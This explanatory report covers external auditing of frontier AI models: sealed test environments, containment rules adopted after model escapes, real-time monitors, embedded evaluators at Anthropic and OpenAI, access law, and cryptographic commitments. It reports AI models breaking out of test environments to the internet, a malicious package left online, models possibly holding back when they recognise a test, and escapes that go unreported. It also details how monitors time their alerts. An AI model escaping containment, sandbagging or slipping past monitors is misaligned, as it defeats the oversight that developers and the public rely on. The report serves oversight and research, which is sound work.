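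In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype for developers and auditors who don't trust each other, and ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, another model with public weights. These projects are good evidence that both sides can keep their secrets during a simple test, but much weaker evidence that they can do so during a long cybersecurity test in which a frontier model runs across many chips and uses tools.

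The agreed program is the weak point. If it releases full answers, the auditor can read hazardous text, and if it releases only a score, nobody can check the grading. A dishonest auditor might also hide instructions in the program that leak information about the weights through the results. The developer therefore has to inspect the program, which has to be written so that inspection doesn't reveal the questions.

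Encryption also hides misuse from the developer's usual monitoring. The two sides could run a monitor inside the protected area and let it release only an alert, but the developer would have to trust that alert without reading the text that triggered it.

### Rules adopted after the summer of 2026

After the break-ins and AISI's incident, the companies and AISI concentrated on containing the models they test. Anthropic's new practices for outside testers are the most specific. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following:

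1. **Seal the environment.** By default, the test has no internet access and can connect only to the model's own programming interface. The tester keeps the access keys outside the environment, where the model can't take them, and verifies the set-up before every evaluation.
2. **Try to break it first.** The model under test looks for weaknesses in the environment's configuration and then tries to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision. The tester tells it to stop and report if it succeeds.
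3. **Check that the task is possible.** Agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task has no solution.
4. **State the limits as instructions.** The tester should write "You should not access the internet", rather than "You do not have internet access".
5. **Monitor in real time.** If the model goes outside the agreed scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

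The wording rule is a low-effort response to a problem that occurred in the summer. Anthropic thinks that telling Claude it had no internet access, when it did, may have led the model to question whether the systems it found were real. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied even though Claude had access.

The escape test offers limited reassurance, because a model that fails to escape may lack the ability or may have recognised the test and held back. A model might also escape without reporting it, which is presumably why Anthropic wants people to watch closely and suggests putting the environment inside a second one.

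Anthropic has resumed external cyber evaluations under these practices and says it follows them internally. For tests that need the internet, it will work with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. The practices don't cover customers who use safeguarded models, and Anthropic is preparing separate practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

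OpenAI has published more detail about its own research environments than about what it expects from outsiders. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code. It designed its network controls so that one compromised task or service doesn't by itself open a route to the internet, which is how its models got out before the Hugging Face breach. The strictest rules apply to Astra and all cyber-related work.

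OpenAI also requires monitoring for all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. Activation classifiers check every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the monitored work's computing use.

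If both steps took the full 30 minutes, a model could keep going for an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package stayed online. Anthropic's classifier for its internal cyber evaluations is instead designed to block an escape attempt before it runs and then end the task. With automatic blocking, a false alarm can ruin a legitimate run, so an auditor should report how many runs the monitor ended.

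OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, decides on their requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping a test. It has promised testers recommended controls, which leave more room for differences between testers than Anthropic's request for a commitment. Irregular is writing a white paper on running cyber tests safely, and OpenAI expects to contribute.

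AISI runs its own tests on several companies' models, so it had to change its practice. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it then tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. It had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October. Real-time monitoring should address one weakness, since AISI took three days to notice the behaviour in July.

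These rules bind only those who adopt them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers, but that the practices it helps establish could later inform formal standards. Anthropic's practices and OpenAI's research rules also do little about leaked transcripts, which are the main danger in a biology test without tools.

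### A worked example with 200 biology questions

Suppose an auditor wants to test how well a helpful-only model answers 200 hazardous biology questions. The auditor wrote the questions and wants to reuse them next year. The model will answer each question once, in text, without tools. The controls below combine the published recommendations into one possible arrangement.

**Approval.** The auditor explains that the released model is unsuitable because it refuses most of the questions. The application names four people who need access, one to run the test and three biology experts to grade it. The developer screens all four. One of its employees approves the application, and another creates the accounts. The auditor and developer also agree on how long the auditor will keep the answers and who may read them.

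The auditor estimates that each answer will take about 3,000 tokens, including reasoning, for a total of 600,000. The developer sets a limit of one million, which leaves room to repeat failed requests.

The developer loads the helpful-only model onto separate servers. The auditor's workspace can reach that model and nothing else. The person running the test logs in with a physical security key and receives a credential that expires at the end of the day. The account expires after ten working days. Graders cannot send questions to the model.

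Before asking the real questions, the auditor sends 20 harmless ones to check that the connection works and the answers come back complete. If classifiers are still on, the auditor should ask the developer to switch off the relevant ones before continuing.

The endpoint has zero data retention, so the developer stores only the account name, the times and the token counts. The answers go into an encrypted workspace that blocks exports. A hosting company that both sides accept runs the workspace, because the developer would be storing the questions if it ran the workspace itself. The workspace calculates a fingerprint of each transcript and sends the fingerprint to the developer.

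If someone stole the credential on the first morning, they could get at most about 330 answers of the expected length. That would still be serious, but the developer would see the number of requests pass the expected 220 and could cancel the account that day.

Two experts grade each answer separately inside the sealed workspace, and a third settles disagreements. At ten minutes per answer, the first two need about 67 hours in total. An automated grader would be faster, but the auditor could use one only if it also ran inside the workspace. Sending the answers to an ordinary commercial model would take them out of the workspace, and the model's classifiers might block them.

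The experts score each answer but don't write corrections, since a corrected answer would be more dangerous than the original. If they judge 84 of the 200 answers correct, the success rate is 42%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Only the totals leave the workspace, after someone has checked the file.

**Deletion.** The auditor keeps the answers for 30 days in case the developer disputes the grading. The hosting company then destroys the encryption key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups. The auditor keeps the questions, scores and fingerprints. Nobody can regrade the answers once the key is destroyed, so the two sides might reasonably agree on a longer period if the result is likely to influence a decision about release.

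**Closing the account.** The account should already have expired, but Hurel and colleagues recommend a termination checklist and a search for dormant accounts. The developer removes all four people's permissions and takes the helpful-only model off the servers. Someone then tries the old login to check that it fails.

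## Who decides what auditors may see?

In most cases, the developer decides which models, documents and employees an auditor can reach, and it can refuse requests for more. EU law lets regulators demand access for themselves, and developers that sign a voluntary EU code commit to giving outside evaluators access.

### The promise of employee-like access

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outside auditors who work inside a developer's organisation for weeks or months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

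Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluation as giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. This would let them check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, which tests of a finished model cannot establish.

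Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. But a model can do harm inside the company long before then, and the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. That seems right, since the models involved were running in an internal test. But an embedded evaluator might have missed the behaviour too, since OpenAI's own staff had full access and missed several warning signs.

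"Employee-like" is also a vague standard, because a junior engineer and a head of safety see very different things. METR proposed a more exact one in October 2026, in a document quoted by Mother Jones. Evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as a typical employee studying similar questions. An auditor studying how a model is trained would see the training code, but not necessarily the company's finances.

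### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will test and attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

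Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which it justifies by the urgency of the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

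Accenture's fee doesn't break these conditions unless it depends on the results, but its other business with Anthropic is a problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. An evaluator with that much at stake might soften its criticism without anyone asking it to. Accenture does have a large workforce and experience of how companies use AI, and few non-profit auditors could expand as quickly.

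Non-profit auditors face questions about independence too. METR is in talks with Anthropic about joining parts of the programme with METR's own money. According to The Straits Times, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who doubt METR's independence because of its links to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers supply access and free use of their models.

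Anthropic has promised the broadest access of any developer, but it has published few terms for that access. It acknowledges that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI hosted a trial of deep access before either company made its pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, and that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and issued them devices that never left the building.

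In November, OpenAI replaced such one-off visits with a programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the 16th, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave. Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

Depending on the task, assessors can receive saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the responsible staff, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No assessor automatically gets all of these. The table compares the specific arrangements, including Anthropic's, using press reports and descriptions from the companies and assessors.

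| Assessor | Question or task | What it may see | Whom it may speak to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's, with details still unsettled | Employees, directly |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected released and unreleased models, intermediate versions, relevant code and data, reasoning traces, rewards given in training, monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
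| METR, at OpenAI | Did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not given |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
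| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What is happening inside models during training? | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own software | OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its work |

*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model receives rewards for good results. It matters to METR and Apollo because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat or to hide its mistakes.

Apollo Research has the largest published commitment of time and staff. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach over six days. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so in internal use, and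 whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out six weeks of access from early December. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow this with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce can review OpenAI's tests and run some of its own on the models. Reviewing existing tests alone can't easily reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

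METR's assignment covers a narrow subject, but METR sets its own priorities for the chosen training run and can design experiments to draw out misbehaviour. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a broader assessment of its monitoring, but the scope is not yet settled.

Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi compares this to contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An outsider who helps a developer debug a model can make it safer, but is then badly placed to judge whether the fixes worked.

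### Who pays OpenAI's assessors

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices, infrastructure and workspace. METR has a general policy of refusing compensation, so its arrangement is much the same. In its 2025 account of outside testing, OpenAI said that it offers every assessor compensation, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results.

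An auditor that refuses a fee removes one source of pressure but still depends on the company for access. If it criticises the company, it could not be invited back, which may matter more to a specialist organisation than the fee. Pooled funding, which Anthropic favours in the long run, wouldn't solve this unless someone other than the developer also chose the auditor.

### What OpenAI may refuse

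OpenAI's control begins with the choice of what METR investigates. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment that included internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". If METR finds that a model learned to conceal errors during the chosen training run, it can trace the behaviour through saved versions of that model, but it has no assured way to check whether the same thing happened in other runs.

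OpenAI can also turn down individual requests from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because much of what Apollo wants to see, such as training data and rewards, is plausibly both sensitive and embarrassing, and OpenAI judges which reason applies.

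Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying proprietary information to rivals, and an evaluator who works for several developers could do this unintentionally.

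If Transluce objects to a refusal, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The executives and the committee are both above the team Transluce is assessing, but they are still within OpenAI's own structure.

The strongest protection in these agreements may be the auditor's right to disclose the limits on its access. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency". By contrast, under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the terms of the agreement were themselves confidential. In the summer trial, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Disclosing a refusal doesn't give the auditor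 the missing evidence, but it lets readers discount the findings accordingly and gives the company some reason not to refuse.

### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Outside auditors also can't talk to staff as freely as employees can. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore couldn't discuss doubts about a safety decision with Apollo in any depth without the company knowing.

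Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none has access to the internal messaging system, Slack. Transcripts show what a model did, but staff messages could be especially important evidence because they show when people noticed, whom they told and why they did or didn't stop the run.

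thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. The criticism is a little too sweeping, since Apollo and METR will both examine OpenAI's monitoring records. But finding that a monitor missed something is different from finding that the company broke a promise to act on its alerts.

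Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI have the final say on much of its content or set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) Different terms are reasonable when assessors are investigating different questions. Giving a company the final say over access is the more serious problem, because it could refuse the few requests that matter while granting all the others.

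OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can get formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims.

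OpenAI is giving these assessors material that outsiders have rarely seen, but this isn't what Altman promised in September. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics thezvi quotes, considers the collaborations reasonable as a first step. Transluce's assessment, planned for 2027, will be an early test of whether OpenAI treats them as only a first step.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he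 added. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI's account is quite different. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what they had described in their open letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that the company was no more specific. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

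Nobody outside the company can settle this dispute from the published statements. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't discuss, and the researchers may have been doing what their jobs required. Whichever account is right, the dispute matters to auditors because other employees who don't know what they may share will probably tell them less, even in conversations OpenAI has approved. Clear written rules on what staff may share would protect both the company's secrets and the people answering auditors' questions.

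Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, but Korbak described the November terms as evidence that Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

### How much assurance the access can support

The four assurance levels for audits, AAL-1 to AAL-4, can be used to judge terms of access by what an audit could establish under them. At AAL-1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and more independent checking of the company's claims. AAL-3 and AAL-4 move towards continuous verification, and only AAL-4 is meant to withstand deliberate deception.

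The Transluce pilot looks closest to AAL-1, because it lasts six weeks and covers a selected set of tests and models. Apollo's four months of work on training and internal use probably goes further in some respects. But an auditor can't rule out deception when the company chooses the models, the staff and many of the records. Longer visits wouldn't change that unless the auditor could also take its own samples.

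Full access to a model's internals doesn't by itself bring high assurance, because the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what an auditor can do with a model, while the assurance levels describe confidence in a conclusion.

### Researchers without an agreement

Most researchers will never get agreements like these. They test models through ordinary accounts, under terms of service that typically forbid attempts to get past safeguards. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice can look exactly like someone who wants the advice. The developer may close the account, and the researcher then can't repeat the experiment. Someone who shows a legislator how to obtain a blocked answer runs the same risk.

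In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed that AI developers offer a *safe harbour* for good-faith testing. A developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules on disclosing vulnerabilities (the legal part) and not to suspend their accounts for that research (the technical part).

The technical part is harder to deliver, because automated systems close many accounts before anyone considers the user's motive. Under the proposal, developers would let trusted universities or non-profits vet researchers, or set up an independent appeals process for suspended accounts. Outside vetting would also stop a developer from favouring researchers it expects to be friendly.

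One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Registering projects in advance would make that harder, and developers could still block requests that posed a serious danger. A safe harbour therefore protects researchers without giving them additional access. They still need the developer's agreement to use a helpful-only model or see the raw chain of thought.

### The EU's code and the Commission's powers

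The EU has gone further than a safe harbour. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and test them against attack. The Act doesn't specify how much outsiders should see, but much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators, and Meta declined to sign.

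Under that chapter, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model. To qualify, evaluators must have the relevant expertise, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The signatory can skip outside evaluation only if the model is similarly safe to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or if an early search for evaluators, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody suitable. In the second case, the signatory must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

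The Code cites at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. The figure is guidance, so a company could argue that a simple test needs less time.

After release, signatories must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", including their chains of thought, if they have them. The Code's example of the second is a helpful-only model, "if it exists", so a developer that never made one apparently doesn't have to create one for evaluators. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

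This part of the Code includes its own safe harbour, which bars signatories from retaliating against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy. The company also needs permission to train on their questions and the answers. As written, this is the most complete answer to the problems of both embedded evaluators and independent researchers, but much depends on how many evaluators a company considers "adequate" and the criteria it uses to select them.

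The Commission also has powers under Article 92 of the Act that don't depend on the Code. Its AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents a company has supplied aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and must state its reasons and a deadline.

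A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines from 2 August 2026. The Act also requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how evaluations work and how it selects experts.

Article 92 refers to access to "the model" and doesn't mention helpful-only versions or raw reasoning. Its reference to other technical means may be broad enough to cover them, and an evaluation of a model's hazardous abilities would make little sense without access to them. But a company could dispute that reading. The power belongs to the Commission, so an auditor can get access under it only as an expert the Commission appoints.

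### American law and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. A company can meet these requirements without showing any outsider a blocked answer. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

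The same law protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people with responsibility inside the company. Outside auditors aren't on that list, so it may not protect an employee who takes a concern to an embedded evaluator.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian approach. It focuses on safety frameworks and incident reports, and doesn't give private auditors a right to query an unprotected model.

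The main national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed at the end of September 2026. They committed to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide stresses that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. The accord may have encouraged those agreements, but it gives auditors no way to challenge a refusal of access.

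Investigators have more leverage because their proceedings can force a company to hand over records. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry, and ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents of lost control, including the Hugging Face breach. But such proceedings usually begin after something has gone wrong, and they aren't designed to test what the next model can do.

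### When creating the output is a crime

A developer's consent doesn't always make a test legal. In the UK, it is a crime to make or possess indecent images of children, including AI-generated ones. An auditor who tested an image model's safeguards by asking for such images could therefore commit an offence if the safeguards failed. Developers had the same problem with their own models. They could test whether a model refused, but couldn't keep trying to get past its safeguards without risking an offence.

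In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations like the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models could produce child sexual abuse material. The amendment also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it would bring together experts to help design safeguards against leaks and to support the testers.

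The proposal would protect authorised testers rather than create a general defence for research. A university group or a journalist with good intentions would still break the law by testing without authorisation, and nobody would be allowed to show the images to the public. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be compulsory. The proposal wouldn't give testers a right to access the model, so a developer could still prevent a test by refusing to provide a version without filters.

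## How can findings be shown without releasing the content?

An auditor's most convincing evidence is often text that would be dangerous to publish. Suppose an auditor wants to persuade a legislator that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Sharing the model's full answer could spread the instructions, but if the auditor only says the answer was correct, the legislator can't verify the claim.

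There are several ways to show part of the evidence:

| Form | What the audience can verify | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Scores without transcripts | The arithmetic, and whether the result fits other published scores | Which model is best at which hazardous task |
| Redacted transcripts | How the model behaved in the passages shown | Missing details that an expert can work out from the rest |
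| Harmless stand-in tasks | Everything about the stand-in, since others can repeat it | Any method of getting past safeguards that also works on dangerous requests |
| Closed briefing | That the material exists, and whether it is correct if an expert is present | Whatever people remember, write down or photograph |
| Supervised live demonstration | How the system responds to a few requests on one day | Whatever appears on the screen |
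| Review by a second auditor | Who the reviewer was, what access it had and what it concluded | Anything the second auditor stores or passes on |

A score is the safest of these to publish, but readers can't tell from it whether the test was sound. Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.6's results on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported.

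Redacted transcripts show more, but whoever selects the passages can mislead readers by choosing unrepresentative ones. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a demonstrator who runs it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one success. Demonstrators should therefore state the number of attempts and, where possible, pick the extracts at random.

Stand-in tasks, such as AISI's simulated company network and the chemistry questions that Bowen and colleagues used, avoid dangerous content altogether. The audience still has to accept that success on the stand-in predicts success on the real task. That is probably easier to accept in cybersecurity, where an attack on a simulated network uses much the same skills as a real one, than in biology, where the hardest steps may be specific to one pathogen.

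In a closed briefing, officials can see the dangerous answer itself. Few legislators could judge whether the answer would work, so they need their own expert present. The public learns only what the officials choose to say afterwards.

On 30 September 2026, METR published its president Chris Painter's written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face breach and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents. Without OpenAI's agreement, public testimony presumably couldn't include the raw reasoning that OpenAI had kept out of the public report on the breach, so senators would have had to rely on METR's account of it.

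A live demonstration is hard to fake if the audience chooses the requests. The demonstration behind Bloomberg's report on a group's unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview was good evidence that the group could use the model, but not of what the group had done with it. A short demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeds 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. To limit leaks, the demonstrator can show the audience only the opening lines of an answer and let an expert read the rest on a separate screen.

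A second auditor can read everything, but then one more organisation must keep it secret. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

For an official deciding whether to act, the best combination is probably a score from the full test plus a closed session where the official's own expert checks a random sample of the answers.

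### Committing to a finding before revealing it

A demonstrator can also prove that a finding exists in writing now and reveal its content later. This is called a *cryptographic commitment*, and it uses the same kind of fingerprint that can identify a model's weights:

1. The auditor writes down the finding, including the model version, the prompts and the answers.
2. The auditor's computer generates a long random value and joins it to the text.
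3. The computer calculates a fingerprint of the two together: fingerprint = hash(random value + finding).
4. The auditor publishes the fingerprint somewhere that other people will keep dated copies of it.
5. When it is safe, the auditor reveals the finding and the random value. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches.

The random value stops people from guessing the finding. Without it, an outsider could uncover a simple finding such as "the model passed the danger threshold" by calculating the fingerprints of that sentence and its opposite and seeing which one matched. A 256-bit random value has about 10^77 possibilities, too many for anyone to try.

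A match proves that the text existed when the auditor published the fingerprint and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the text is true, since an auditor can also commit to a mistake or a lie. An auditor could also commit to two opposite findings and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. A public list whose entries can't be removed makes this much harder.

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, according to Anthropic's *Securing critical software for the AI era*, it published a fingerprint of the details and promised to reveal them once the flaws were fixed.

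Anthropic's public list of commitments had grown to 7,349 by 2 November 2026, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry starts as a fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the software's maintainers, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws an entry, the fingerprint stays on the list, so Anthropic can't remove its mistakes unnoticed.

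The dates are weaker evidence than the fingerprints because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the fingerprint. To prove when a fingerprint appeared, an outsider needs an independent copy of the list. Anthropic describes each fingerprint as covering one finding's details and doesn't mention adding a random value, which would stop someone from guessing the text and checking the guess against the fingerprint. This matters more for a one-line result than for a long technical description, which is hard to guess.

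The dashboard also shows why a commitment can't replace checking. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Fingerprints of the other 367 would have been just as valid. Anthropic sent a further 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review and warns that some may be false.

This method suits software flaws because publishing them becomes much safer once users have installed a fix. A correct answer about a pathogen may never be safe to publish, but an auditor could still commit to each answer separately and open a few of them in private. Suppose the auditor has graded 200 answers, and an official picks 20 at random for an expert to regrade. If the auditor had graded 10% of the answers wrongly, the sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one mistake. Because of the commitments, the official could also be sure that the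 auditor hadn't rewritten the answers after learning which ones were picked. The expert has to regrade the sample before the auditor deletes the answers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic has let METR act as the second auditor for its reports on *sabotage risk*, the risk that its models' autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR read the unredacted reports and assessed how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements with the reports.

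The pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the unredacted version described how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR agreed that these details were commercially sensitive or could help people misuse models, and found the redactions justified on balance.

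METR asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing material, which concerned how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training that combines computing power with improvements in method. METR considered the estimate important to its assessment but couldn't verify it directly, so it had to trust Anthropic's figures. Readers in turn had to trust METR's judgement.

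Anthropic also answered a checklist of METR's assumptions, but METR couldn't publish the answers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

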